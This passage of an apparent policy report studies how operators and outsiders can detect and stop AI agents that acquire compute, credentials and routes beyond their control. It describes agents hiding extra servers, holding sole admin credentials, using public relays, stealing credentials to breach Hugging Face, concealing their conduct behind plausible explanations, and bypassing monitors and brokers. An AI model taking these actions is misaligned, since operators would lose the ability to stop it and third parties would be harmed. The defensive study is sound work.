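To see how much this matters, let the three signs be new compute, a new route and a new issuer of credentials. Assume that 1% of legitimate acquisitions show the first, 2% the second and 5% the third, and that an illicit acquisition always shows the second and third. These figures give the ratios used above. Now suppose that 60 of the 9,999 legitimate acquisitions are backup projects, each with all three signs. The overall percentages can stay exactly as they were, but the result is very different:

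| Signs present | False alarms if signs are independent | Chance that the alarm is right | False alarms with 60 backup projects | Chance that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 0.9% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Compute and route | 2 | 31% | 61 | 1.5% |
| Compute, route and issuer | 0.1 | 90% | 60 | 1.5% |

The second and third signs ruled out the 40 false alarms that were easy to dismiss, but not the backup projects. A single backup project in the year would cut the 90% to about 45%. A company that estimated each ratio separately and multiplied them would be almost certain that it had caught an escaping system, even though the activity was probably its own infrastructure team's work.

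Another sign of the same kind, such as copying a large amount of data to the new site, would help very little, because backup projects do that too. The company needs evidence that is rare among backup projects.

### Looking at control instead of the purchase

An escaping system and a careful engineer might buy the same servers, but the engineer's employer can still turn the engineer's servers off. Five questions follow from this difference. Neither Axelsson nor the EU rules combine these questions into a test for escape, so the test is based on reasoning about what an operator needs to stop a system.

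The most important test is whether the operator can still withdraw the resource without the system's cooperation. A contractual right to terminate isn't enough, because the notice period could run for weeks while the copies carry on working. Staff should withdraw access from one server and see whether the server stops. A legitimate resilience project can fail this test because the only engineer with the password is on holiday, but the company should fix that fault anyway.

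Staff should also check whether a named person requested the resource before it appeared. An agent can write a convincing request afterwards, so staff need to compare the time of the request with the provider's record of when the resource was created. They should then ask the named person to confirm the request through a channel the agent can't write to. Many legitimate purchases made during an outage will fail this check, because people file the request after buying.

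An inventory can show who owns a resource and what it is for. The detailed EU rules require firms to record each asset's owner, the business function it supports, its links to other assets and whether it is exposed to the internet. An asset with a recorded owner but no recorded function is worth investigating. An agent may be able to edit the inventory, so the provider's list of resources is a better starting point.

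The company can learn more from including the resource in its shutdown drills. A recovery test checks whether the service keeps running after losing its main site, while a shutdown drill checks whether it stops. Staff can test both in one exercise by switching to the backup and then withdrawing that too. A backup's absence from past drills is weak evidence of anything, though. In a survey that the technology site TFiR reported, only 7% of organisations tested their disaster recovery monthly, a third tested it once a year, and 22% of respondents did not know how often it was tested.

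Capacity is the least reliable of the five because buying more than the service uses today is common. A backup is supposed to sit idle, and Business Standard reports that Google's customers are already discussing the capacity they will need in 2028 and 2029. A more useful check is whether the backup contains equipment or runs programs that the main site does not.

Even one of these questions could narrow the search more than the two extra purchase signs. Suppose staff can withdraw 57 of the 60 honest backup projects but can't withdraw an illicit acquisition nine times in ten. Three honest cases and, on average, 0.81 illicit ones would then fail the test, so about 21% of failures would be illicit. Staff would have about four cases a year to examine closely instead of 61. The other four questions can't be multiplied in as if they were independent, because a careless team is likely to fail several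 at once.

The false alarms are also more useful to investigate. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false positives deserve the same close analysis as true ones. An alarm set off by a server purchase may teach the company nothing, but one set off because nobody there can turn a server off reveals a problem, whoever bought the server.

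These questions only work on resources that somebody knows about, so they would have missed the application that OpenAI's agents took over at Modal.

### Two requests for a backup region

Suppose a company runs its customer-support service on 40 servers in Northern Virginia, with an AI agent maintaining it. After an outage, somebody proposes a backup in Ohio and somebody else proposes one in Oregon. Both proposals include 40 servers, a private network link and a second credential issuer, and both people give the outage as the reason, so an alarm based on purchases would not distinguish between the two.

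| Question | Ohio | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff withdraw it? | Yes, they stopped a test server in four minutes | No, the only administrator credential is in a vault that the agent manages |
| Did a named person ask first? | The head of infrastructure asked three weeks earlier | The agent filed the request two hours after the first server started, and an engineer approved it the next morning |
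| Is it in the inventory? | 40 servers listed, 40 on the provider's list | 40 servers listed, 46 on the provider's list |
| Does it take part in drills? | Every quarter | Exempt, in order to protect recovery capacity |
| Does the capacity fit? | Yes | 40 servers fit, but six more have AI processors that the main site lacks |

The Oregon request looks bad, but each answer could have an innocent explanation. The agent may have been told to keep the service running and bought servers quickly during the outage. It may store all its credentials in the same vault. The six extra servers could be left over from a failed test. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiments, agents told to stay available also launched copies that nobody had specifically requested.

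The company can act before it decides what the agent intended. Staff should first take over the administrator credential without going through the agent, and ask the provider for help if they can't. They should then isolate the six unlisted servers and leave the other 40 alone. The six are the urgent ones because they could run 48 copies of a model such as Qwen3.6-27B if they have eight processors each.

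If the Oregon project was legitimate, the company has lost a few hours of staff time and gained a backup it can control. Shutting down the whole region on suspicion would be riskier, because if Northern Virginia failed again that night, customers would have no support service and the company would have partly caused the outage.

### True reasons that leave something out

The Oregon request was truthful about the outage. A backup region would have protected the service, and an engineer who checked that claim would have confirmed it. The problem was that the request omitted the six extra servers and the fact that only the agent could administer the region.

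Examining the reasons for the request more closely would not have helped much. The request should instead list every server, route and credential that the project will create, along with who can withdraw each one. After delivery, staff compare the list with the provider's records and remove whatever isn't on it. Under the EU Act, firms are already expected to verify changes as well as approve them, so a bank could make this comparison part of that verification.

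The comparison delays the backup, which leaves the service exposed to an outage. Suppose the comparison takes two days, and the main region fails once a year at an unpredictable time. The chance that the failure falls in those two days is 2 ÷ 365, or about 0.55%. For a company that loses $100,000 in such an outage, the expected cost of the delay is about $550.

Large companies could lose far more. Haranas cites an estimate by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, that a high-impact outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. At that rate, a 15-hour outage would cost about $28 million, and the two-day delay would have an expected cost of about $152,000. Such a company should pay for enough staff to finish the comparison in an hour, or let the backup start work while staff hold the only administrator credential.

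### Many small steps

An agent could also add resources so gradually that no single purchase stands out. If it starts with 40 servers and adds 2% a week, it will have 112 after a year. An alarm set for weekly growth above 5% would never go off. Axelsson describes a related weakness in detectors that learn what is normal from past behaviour. An attacker can train them to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

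The operator can compare the total with the last amount a person approved, instead of with last week's total. An alarm set at 10% above the approved amount would go off in the fifth week. It would also go off about ten times a year for a legitimate service growing at the same rate. If staff were slow to respond, that service could run out of capacity when demand peaked. The total has to include every account that serves the system, or the agent could spread its purchases over several accounts.

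Some small steps affect control of a system while adding little capacity. The EU Act requires firms to look for single points of failure, and good engineers remove them. But a single point of failure may also be the last way the operator alone can stop a system. In the earlier example with two payers and two issuers, a ticket could have accurately described the second issuer as removing a single point of failure.

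After each change, the operator should therefore recheck which cut sets (groups of dependencies whose joint loss stops every copy) it can still withdraw by itself. It could refuse a second issuer, but it would give up reliability. An issuer that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. With a second, equally reliable issuer that fails independently, both would be down at once for only about half a minute a year.

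The company can keep most of that benefit by controlling both issuers itself. Staff then have more work, because they must protect and maintain two issuers and be ready to withdraw both at once, but the company loses much less reliability than it would by refusing the second.

### Approval in good faith

The engineer who approved the Oregon request acted honestly. Most engineers would judge a plan proposed after a real outage by whether it was good engineering, and this one was. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake on 27 June, when a correct explanation of the port sweep persuaded them to let the test continue.

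A second reviewer could ignore the merits of the plan and answer only the questions about control, using the provider's records instead of the request. If each review takes two hours, reviewing 60 backup projects a year would take 120 hours, or about three working weeks. Reviewing all 10,000 acquisitions would take 20,000 hours, or more than ten full-time staff. The review should therefore cover only acquisitions that add a new source of compute, a new route or a new credential issuer. The alarm on totals should cover ordinary growth.

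Reviewers get tired of false alarms as well. According to the abstract of *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, which govern how defenders respond to signals. Waiting may suit some break-ins, but it is dangerous when the alarm is about new compute, because an agent may be able to install a working model there within an hour. An operator can safely wait for more evidence only if the agent can't use the resource yet.

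Approvals are likely to be least careful during an outage, when the pressure to restore service is strongest and unusual requests are common. Axelsson cites a 1948 observation that staff who are used to false burglar alarms are more likely to be lax about an alarm. Emergency purchases can't wait for a full review, but a company can let one person approve them at once and have a second reviewer check them the next day.

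That still leaves the agent a night to use whatever it has obtained. The company can reduce the risk by making staff the only administrators of emergency resources from the start, which takes minutes if they have already set up the accounts. The agent would then have to ask a person for some changes during the outage, and recovery would be slower if that person was asleep.

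## Monitoring from outside with public data

A company has the records to check who approved a server and who can turn it off. Outsiders usually have to trust the company to look and to report what it finds. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how much outsiders could detect for themselves using open-source intelligence. This method draws conclusions from information anyone can obtain, such as company filings, domain registrations and satellite images.

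Over twelve weeks in a research programme at Arcadia Impact, the team reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners, including AI security engineers, human rights investigators and people who track nuclear proliferation. The interviews followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets researchers use what someone said but not reveal who said it. This probably made the interviewees more open, but it also prevents readers from judging how much each one knows. Some of the main findings are based on only three or four interviews.

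### Two threat models

The first threat model is a power-seeking agent, which escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, money and other resources. In the team's hypothetical scenario, an agent expects that it may be modified or shut down after an upcoming evaluation. It obtains extra compute through requests that look legitimate and uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers. Several copies are already running by the time researchers try to isolate the agent.

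The second model is institutional compromise, in which an organisation gives an AI system legitimate access to important systems and the AI gradually exceeds its intended role. In this scenario, a military logistics system makes its own supply decisions for six months while giving explanations that satisfy its supervisors. The system needs no outside resources and no abilities beyond those of current systems. Bollinger and colleagues cite a small real example from December 2025, when an AWS coding agent that was supposed to fix a bug instead deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

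The team wants monitors to catch an authorised system when it starts to acquire outside resources, which moves it from the second model to the first. They wrote that deployed systems did not yet seem able to make this move on their own. But OpenAI's agents had already done something very similar in tests, and had been using outside relays for four weeks when the paper came out on 23 June 2026.

### The twelve traces

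The paper rates twelve observable traces by how feasible they are to detect and how much they would reveal:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations posted by users that show an AI system disobeying or manipulating people | High | High |
| Work far beyond what a task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that serve AI models | Medium | High |
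| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected external connections or replication | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Public code, including leaked keys and signs of unapproved AI tools | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Information about vendors' security and supply chains | Medium | Medium |
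| Habits in how agents set up domains and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

These ratings are rough judgements. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of the last trace as medium here but low in another table in the paper. They give no detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't calculate likelihood ratios from the table.

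### Domains, leaked keys and procurement records

Of the twelve traces, unexpected connections or replication is the closest to this report's subject and has the lowest feasibility rating. The team still names it as one of three priorities and says outsiders can monitor all three with existing methods. The low rating is more convincing than that claim, because private companies hold the most useful network records.

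Analysts can search certificate logs and passive DNS databases, which keep a history of the internet addresses that domain names pointed to. If they already know one server that an agent uses, they may be able to use these records to find others with the same hosting or registration details. Finding the first server this way is much harder.

One interviewee suggested looking for habits that agents might have, such as favouring certain domain names or cloud providers, or leaving odd emojis in system health checks. But a habit like this would show only that an AI agent had built something. Suppose a million new websites appear in a month, and agents build 100,000 of them for honest customers and ten for themselves. Even with a perfect test for AI work, investigators would have to check 100,010 sites to find those ten.

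Leaked keys are easier to find, since anyone can search public code for them. A leaked key shows that an agent could have got into an account, but not that one did. Public code may also become less informative. One interviewee said people increasingly keep AI-modified code out of public repositories because they don't trust its quality enough to put their names on it.

Bollinger and colleagues want to use public procurement records to detect institutional compromise. One of their warning signs is spending that shifts towards fewer suppliers. An AI system escaping its operator's control would be more likely to add suppliers, which could look like an improvement by that measure. Procurement records are also public mainly for government bodies. A server rented for $1,000 a month would appear in a private company's records, which outsiders can't see.

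### Traffic to model providers

Many agents run on one machine but use a model hosted on another company's computers, so they send a request over the internet each time they use the model. Only a few companies serve the most capable models, so Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to those companies the most reliable detection point currently available.

The claim seems to come from one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, who called such monitoring "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." The paper presents it as a general finding of the interviews.

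The traffic isn't public, either. The model provider can see it, as can whoever runs the agent's network and that network's internet provider, so in practice this is a method for providers and network owners. A passive DNS database wouldn't normally help outsiders, because it records where a name pointed, not which machine looked it up. The team says outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access, but also writes that a method that required tapping compute providers' traffic would belong to a different kind of institution, with different legal powers.

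They would also struggle to tell which traffic matters. The paper estimates that a very active agent might generate 5 million output tokens a day, costing about $75. At roughly four characters per token, that is 20 megabytes of text. The agent may send the model far more than it gets back, but even a hundred times as much would be only 2 gigabytes, or about an hour of high-definition video. Thousands of legitimate coding agents produce similar traffic, and the team accepts that volume alone is not a reliable sign.

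The method fails completely if the agent runs a downloaded model on its own machine, because the agent then makes no calls to a provider. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent leaves almost no trace visible from outside. Some of their interviewees played down the danger. One said that models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 have "extremely limited" reasoning, and another said that frontier systems need at least 8 to 16 processors.

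That reassurance looks weak given Palisade's experiment, in which Qwen3.6-27B spread to three more machines. The model needs only one suitable processor, which an agent could rent or steal. The method would also miss the copies in the paper's own power-seeking scenario, because an agent that has taken its weights to another server no longer needs its developer to run them.

The team's best reply is that future agents may not bother to take their weights. More of a model's ability now comes from the computing it does while answering, so an agent might prefer to rent access to a hosted model under a false name. Some agents probably would, but the provider could then cut off their access by closing the account. Traffic monitoring therefore works best on agents that somebody can still stop, and it stops working once an agent no longer needs a hosted model.

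An operator could watch for an agent that stays busy while its calls to the hosted model fall, because it may have found another model. Companies also switch to downloaded models to save money, so staff would need to check whether anyone had approved the change.

### Telling rogue agents from ordinary automation

Several interviewees doubted that technical traces could distinguish a rogue agent from legitimate automation. A software engineer called the attempt "futile" because agents increasingly use the same devices, browsers and accounts as people. The engineer recommended monitoring agents as if they were human intruders and judging them by what they produce.

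A security engineer said of years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that." Hand-written signatures for known threats had worked better. But the three interviewees who discussed agents' behaviour saw anomaly detection as the most practical method, and one said it was the best available for new threats. Both views may be right, because people need an example of a threat to write a signature for it.

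Anomaly detection worked for the State Department because its staff knew which programs normally read the department's mail. An outside monitor has no list of normal activity for the whole internet.

Someone monitoring from outside may not know whether they are looking at an AI agent. One interviewee described a social network meant only for AI agents, where later analysis suggested that people ran or directed many of the accounts.

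The three interviewees who discussed behaviour agreed that output was the best clue. They expected a rogue agent to do far more than its task required, or to use the skills of a state-backed hacker for something trivial. This prediction held up less than three weeks after the paper came out, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on a company, partly to find test answers. But most of the evidence was in private logs, so the paper's "high" feasibility rating is too optimistic for outsiders.

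Conversations that users post online are easier to collect. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 of them and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal of its own. These conversations are useful for studying chatbots and coding assistants, but OpenAI's test agents had no users to post their conversations.

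### The five-level warning scale

Outsiders who find something suspicious need a way to say how serious it is. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose one in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They borrow a distinction from military intelligence between an indicator (something to watch for) and an indication (evidence that it is happening).

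The paper's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Unauthorised resource acquisition includes gaining restricted tools, networks or permissions, recruiting people through manipulation, and copying data out to establish a lasting presence elsewhere. The paper suggests detecting such acquisition through unusual service calls, network connections, permission requests and data transfers, few of which outsiders can see.

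The scale has a baseline and five levels above it:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two indicators together in one system |
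| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrective measures don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

An agent taking a credential in a sandbox test would be Level 1. A company's working agent opening one unapproved cloud account would be Level 2. The same behaviour at several companies would be Level 3, and so would a single agent opening an account and then lying about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level the world has reached.

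The July incident is hard to place on the scale. It began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents did measurable harm to another company's working systems, which is a criterion for Level 4. The criteria are joined with semicolons and "and/or", so it isn't clear whether a case must meet all of them. The scale is meant to help organisations agree on responses in advance, which will be difficult if the same incident could be Level 1 or Level 4.

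The scale also gives too little weight to whether the operator can still stop the system. In the earlier example, the operator lost sole control when the agent gained a second credential issuer. If nobody had been harmed and the agent had shown no other indicator, the case could have stayed at Level 2. A better scale would raise the level as soon as the operator could no longer stop every copy without outside help.

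### Checking the traces against July 2026

Bollinger and colleagues noted that nobody had tested their methods on a real incident, because none had been confirmed. OpenAI's incident offers a first check, although a milder one than their power-seeking scenario, since OpenAI could always stop the agents. The table compares what was visible with the first loss of data from Hugging Face, early on 11 July. The dates come mainly from OpenAI:

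| Date | Trace | Who could see it | Time before or after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Relay applications on Hugging Face's platform | Hugging Face, and possibly the public | 46 days before |
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert | OpenAI | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Signs of an intruder on the package server | OpenAI | 6 days before |
| 9 July | Agents' files in an outside storage account | Anyone who knew where to look | 34 hours before |
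| 10 July | Agents find 14 user credentials in a public dataset | Anyone could have found the credentials | 19 hours before |
| 11 July | Commands and stolen data in public datasets | Anyone who knew where to look | Later the same day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement | Everyone | 5 days after |
| 19 July | Alert on identity calls | OpenAI | 8 days after |

An observer watching Hugging Face's servers for calls to a model provider, which the paper describes as the most reliable trace, would almost certainly have found none. The models ran on OpenAI's own systems, and the program that agents left on Hugging Face's servers collected its commands from a public dataset.

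Procurement records would have been no more useful, because there is no sign that the agents bought anything. Certificate logs probably wouldn't have revealed the relays on Hugging Face's platform either.

The public files gave outsiders a better chance of detecting the activity. On 11 July, the program on Hugging Face's servers uploaded its results to a dataset that anyone could open. The next day, agents put an encrypted private archive, split into five parts, in another public dataset. An outsider who noticed and understood the first dataset would have been eight days ahead of OpenAI's decisive alert, but too late to prevent the breach. But Hugging Face hosts a vast number of datasets, and its own staff were better placed than outsiders to notice odd ones.

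Someone who noticed the storage account could have acted before the breach, but would have had only about a day and a half. The relays of 26 May came much earlier, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the public could find them, and a small web relay would not have looked like the work of an escaping AI system. An independent researcher found evidence of the agents' activity from as early as 13 May, but only after everyone knew which company to investigate.

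An outside monitor therefore probably wouldn't have warned earlier than OpenAI's own systems, which raised an alert two weeks before the breach. It might still have alerted OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI found out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

Early public information can also be wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face revised its account over two weeks. On 30 July, Hugging Face clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym played no part, and that an unknown third party had deployed an outside testing system that agents used. A monitor that relied on the first reports to name those responsible could have accused the wrong people.

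### What an outsider could have done

Searching for leaked credentials would have been useful even without knowing who or what else was looking for them, or seeing any sign of an AI agent. Agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials in May and 14 in July, as well as a login for the storage account in a public archive of pasted text. An outsider who found these first could have asked the owners to replace them. This might not have prevented the breach, because the agents might have found others, but it would have closed accounts that they used.

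Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI companies and funded with about $50 million for its first two to three years. They also want governments to require companies to report AI incidents. The July case suggests that such reports would help more than further searches of public data, because OpenAI had the best early evidence. The requirement would have to cover alerts like the one on 27 June, when agents were moving through OpenAI's network but had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

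Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July blamed an autonomous system of AI agents. In response, a monitoring body could also have asked every company that runs large hacking tests to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. If OpenAI had also searched its logs that day, it would probably have found the agents' traffic and could have stopped the tests two days before the agents read 956 of its stored secrets.

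## Approving each acquired resource before it can be used

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose letting an agent order servers, accounts and keys but locking each one until the operator's software approves it. Customer checks, purchase alarms and outside monitoring all try to pick out bad acquisitions after they happen, whereas this method locks every resource by default, so nobody has to judge which ones look suspicious.

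### Six steps from order to use

The design places a broker, a program that the operator controls, between the agent and its suppliers. In the main example, a task may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The broker handles the purchase in six steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks for the machine, and the broker checks the request against the task's limits.
2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside the $20.
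3. **Dispatch.** The broker sends the order with a unique key, so that repeating a lost message doesn't buy a second machine.
4. **Quarantine.** The machine arrives, and its login details go into a vault that the agent can't read.
5. **Resolve.** The broker asks the provider what this particular machine can do.
6. **Activate.** The broker compares the answer with the task's limits, counting everything else already in use, and then approves or refuses.

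In the example, the price is right, the agent had permission to order, and the receipt matches the delivery. But the machine comes with an administrator credential and access to outside networks. The broker discovers this at the fifth step and refuses to approve the machine at the sixth, so the agent gains nothing it can use, though the company may have wasted $20.

If the provider gives no clear answer, the resource stays in quarantine. That is the safe choice if an agent is misbehaving, but it could be harmful in an outage like the one at AWS in October 2025, when a company might need its backup servers while the provider can't describe them.

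Approval gives the agent only a handle, a reference that works through the broker, while the broker keeps the real password or key. The operator therefore holds every resource the agent acquires, and the agent can use them only through the broker. This makes the system easier to stop, but anyone who takes over the broker gains all its credentials at once. Zhu and Wang assume that the agent can't take over the broker. OpenAI's agents did take over the package server that was their permitted way out, so an operator would have to defend the broker much better than that server was defended.

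### What a receipt leaves out

Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor restricted to transaction records can't reliably distinguish harmless resources from dangerous ones. These records include who placed the order, the price, the permission to buy, the product description and the receipt. Suppose two machines have identical records, but one is read-only and the other has administrator rights. The monitor must either approve both, which admits the administrator machine, or refuse both, which blocks the harmless one.

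Guessing doesn't help either, because good and bad machines are equally likely to produce such a record (its likelihood ratio is 1). A monitor that approves a share q of these records at random admits a share q of the bad machines and blocks a share 1 − q of the good ones, so its two error rates always add up to 1.

The proof covers any monitor of this kind, however sophisticated, but only when the records are identical. In practice, an odd price or product name might reveal the bad machine. A provider could also guarantee an upper limit on what a product can do. If it promised that its $20 machines never carry administrator credentials, and kept that promise, the receipt would be enough to rule out those credentials.

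Credentials have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

Zhu and Wang list 39 items of information that the broker needs to close the gap. They looked for each item in 32 parts of public specifications and benchmarks for agent payments, shopping, tools and replication. They found the item in a usable form in only 18 of the 1,248 combinations, and no source supplied all 39. The low count is partly to be expected, because some items describe the broker's own records, which no public standard could contain. But many others have to come from the provider, so somebody must write and maintain software that reads each provider's settings correctly. That may well take more work than any other part of the design.

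### Free workers and refunds

A spending limit doesn't restrict what an agent can do with free resources. Suppose a task allows one active worker, such as a helper agent, and the agent signs up four free ones under four names. It has spent nothing, so it passes any budget check, but it has four times as many workers as the task allows. The broker should approve the first and refuse the other three. The design assumes the broker can recognise that one controller is behind all four names. If the broker can't tell, it must refuse.

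Refunds cause a related problem. An agent could buy a credential for $20 and get its money back while the credential still works. After ten rounds, it could have ten working credentials and its original $20. In Zhu and Wang's design, a refund changes only the payment record. The credential keeps counting towards the limit until the provider confirms that nobody can use it. The agent's own report that it has deleted the credential is not enough.

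### Permissions that are safe only apart

Some permissions are harmless separately but dangerous together. An agent that can both read sensitive data and publish can leak the data, but neither permission alone lets it do so. Zhu and Wang therefore use the rule that an agent may hold either permission but not both. A checker that compares each permission separately with a list of allowed ones will approve both and fail to detect the combination.

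An agent might try to split resources between tasks or names. The broker counts all resources held by the same controller under the same policy together, so a new task doesn't start a new count. The limits must also be "downward closed", which means that if a set of resources is acceptable, every smaller set within it is too. Adding resources to a set that breaks a limit therefore can't make it acceptable. An agent can't exceed a limit by buying in small steps, because the broker refuses the first purchase that would cross it.

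Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a similar joint limit to protect agents from prompt injection, where text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) quotes it as saying that an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. A limit on each session is easier to apply, but it doesn't by itself stop two sessions from sharing what they hold, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board.

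A joint limit could also protect the operator's ability to shut down a system, although Zhu and Wang don't discuss this use. In the earlier example with two cloud providers, the operator lost sole control only when the system had both a second payer, P2, and a second credential issuer, K2. A rule that allowed P2 or K2, but not both, would have blocked whichever came second. The rule is downward closed because taking a resource away never makes a system harder to stop. If the broker holds the credentials for both, the rule should be unnecessary but would still be a sensible second safeguard.

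People still have to decide which combinations of permissions to forbid. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the broker will miss any dangerous combination that nobody listed.

### The tests

Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 60 traces, which are step-by-step records of an acquisition. The traces covered five kinds of resource: paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. There were four harmless traces and eight unsafe ones for each kind. The software accepted all 20 harmless traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones.

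| Stage of rejection | Unsafe traces |
|---|---|
| Delivery | 5 |
| Activation | 25 |
| Use | 10 |

The last row shows why one approval isn't enough. In those ten traces, something such as the policy or the target of the action changed just before the agent used the resource. The broker caught the change because it checks every use again. A broker that approved each resource only once would have missed a quarter of the unsafe traces.

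The researchers fixed the cases and expected results in advance, so they couldn't drop an awkward case later. A rejection counted only if it came at the expected stage with the expected error code, so rejections for the wrong reason didn't count as successes. A separately written checker gave the same results on all 60 traces. These are good precautions against programming mistakes, but the same researchers chose the rules and the attacks, so neither would cover an attack they didn't think of.

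The results also can't give an error rate. Even if the traces were a random sample of real acquisitions, rejecting all 40 unsafe ones and accepting all 20 honest ones would still be compatible with missing about 7% of unsafe acquisitions and blocking about 14% of honest ones. At a company with 10,000 honest acquisitions a year, that would mean blocking 1,400 of them. But the traces repeat eight kinds of attack across five kinds of resource, so they aren't a random sample and even these limits don't apply.

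Zhu and Wang also ran six simpler checks, such as checking only the amount paid. All 60 traces, including the 40 unsafe ones, passed all six. They had built the traces to pass these checks, so the result was inevitable, and they don't present it as a comparison with real products.

The container tests are closer to real use. A container is an isolated environment for running software on a shared computer. The broker created each container without starting it, inspected its settings, issued a certificate, and inspected the container again before starting it. All ten harmless configurations ran, and none of the ten unsafe attempts, with problems such as expired certificates or changed settings, led to an unauthorised start.

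A further test used the parts of two real coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, that send requests to tools. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started anything without authorisation. But no AI model chose any of the requests, and no outside provider took part. The software therefore never had to handle an agent that could try something else after a refusal, as OpenAI's agents did for two months.

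Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A complete trace took a median of about two milliseconds on an Apple M4 Max chip, though this excludes storage, network traffic and the wait for a provider's response.

### Routes around the broker

The guarantee depends on every acquisition passing through the broker. Computer scientists call this complete mediation, a principle that *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. It holds only if the agent has no way to act except through the broker.

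Zhu and Wang state that their guarantee does not cover covert offline resources or social engineering. It also does not cover direct network access or general use of the command line in the two coding agents they studied, which is a serious limitation because coding agents do much of their work through a command line. The broker would never have received requests for ROME's tunnel or for the relays that OpenAI's agents set up, partly through software flaws.

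An operator can try to close these routes in three ways, which *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes from weakest to strongest. Software can check the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the broker's. The operator can put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the broker. Or the broker can keep all the credentials, so that a tool that bypasses it has none to use.

The second measure would probably have blocked ROME's tunnel to an outside address. OpenAI already had something like it, but its agents used the permitted exits as relays. The third measure would have protected OpenAI's own credentials, unless the agents could break into where they were stored. It wouldn't have stopped the agents from using the Hugging Face credentials they found in public. The ranking therefore makes sense when an agent needs its operator's credentials, but much less sense when it can find other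 people's.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) also treats checks on program code as a guard against accidental bypass only. It describes a stronger control in which the operating system lets the agent's program open network connections only to the broker's address. But *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a single leftover credential or direct connection makes mediation incomplete.

Finding every route around a system's checks is difficult even for the person who built it. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 paths went through its system's checks, and discloses six that did not. An operator has at least as much reason to doubt that every path in a large company's network is checked, because many people build the network and it changes every week.

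Operators can also enforce the rule at the resources themselves. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), cloud services reject any change request that lacks the broker's credential, so the agent's route to the cloud doesn't matter. But this works only in accounts that the operator controls, because an account that the agent opened elsewhere will accept the agent's own password.

### Rules the large clouds already have

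The three largest cloud providers already control separately who can create a machine and who can give it permissions. At AWS, a user needs one permission to create a machine and another to attach a role, which is a set of permissions that programs on the machine can use. Without the second check, a user who can't open the company's stored files could start a machine that can, and use it to open them. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* describes the same division for service accounts, which are identities for programs.

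The checks have gaps. Some AWS services create a default role automatically, and users who don't name a role can use the default without the extra permission. Google Cloud once let users of several services attach identities they had no permission to use. It has changed the rule, but the old behaviour persists in some organisations that relied on it.

Default settings can also produce something close to the $20 machine. According to Tenable's *Ensure That Instances Are Not Configured To Use the Default Service Account*, the default identity for Google's rented machines automatically receives the Editor role, which can read and change most of a project's services. Companies can and should switch off this automatic grant, because otherwise an agent that orders a machine with the default settings may receive far more access than its task needs.

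Cloud security tools already look for some dangerous combinations of permissions. Datadog flags any AWS user who can both launch machines and attach any role to them, because the user could gain the powers of every role in the account. The check examines what a user could do, so it can raise a warning before anyone launches a machine. Spotting actual misuse takes more work because AWS makes no separate log entry when someone attaches a role. Staff have to look for it in the record of the machine's creation.

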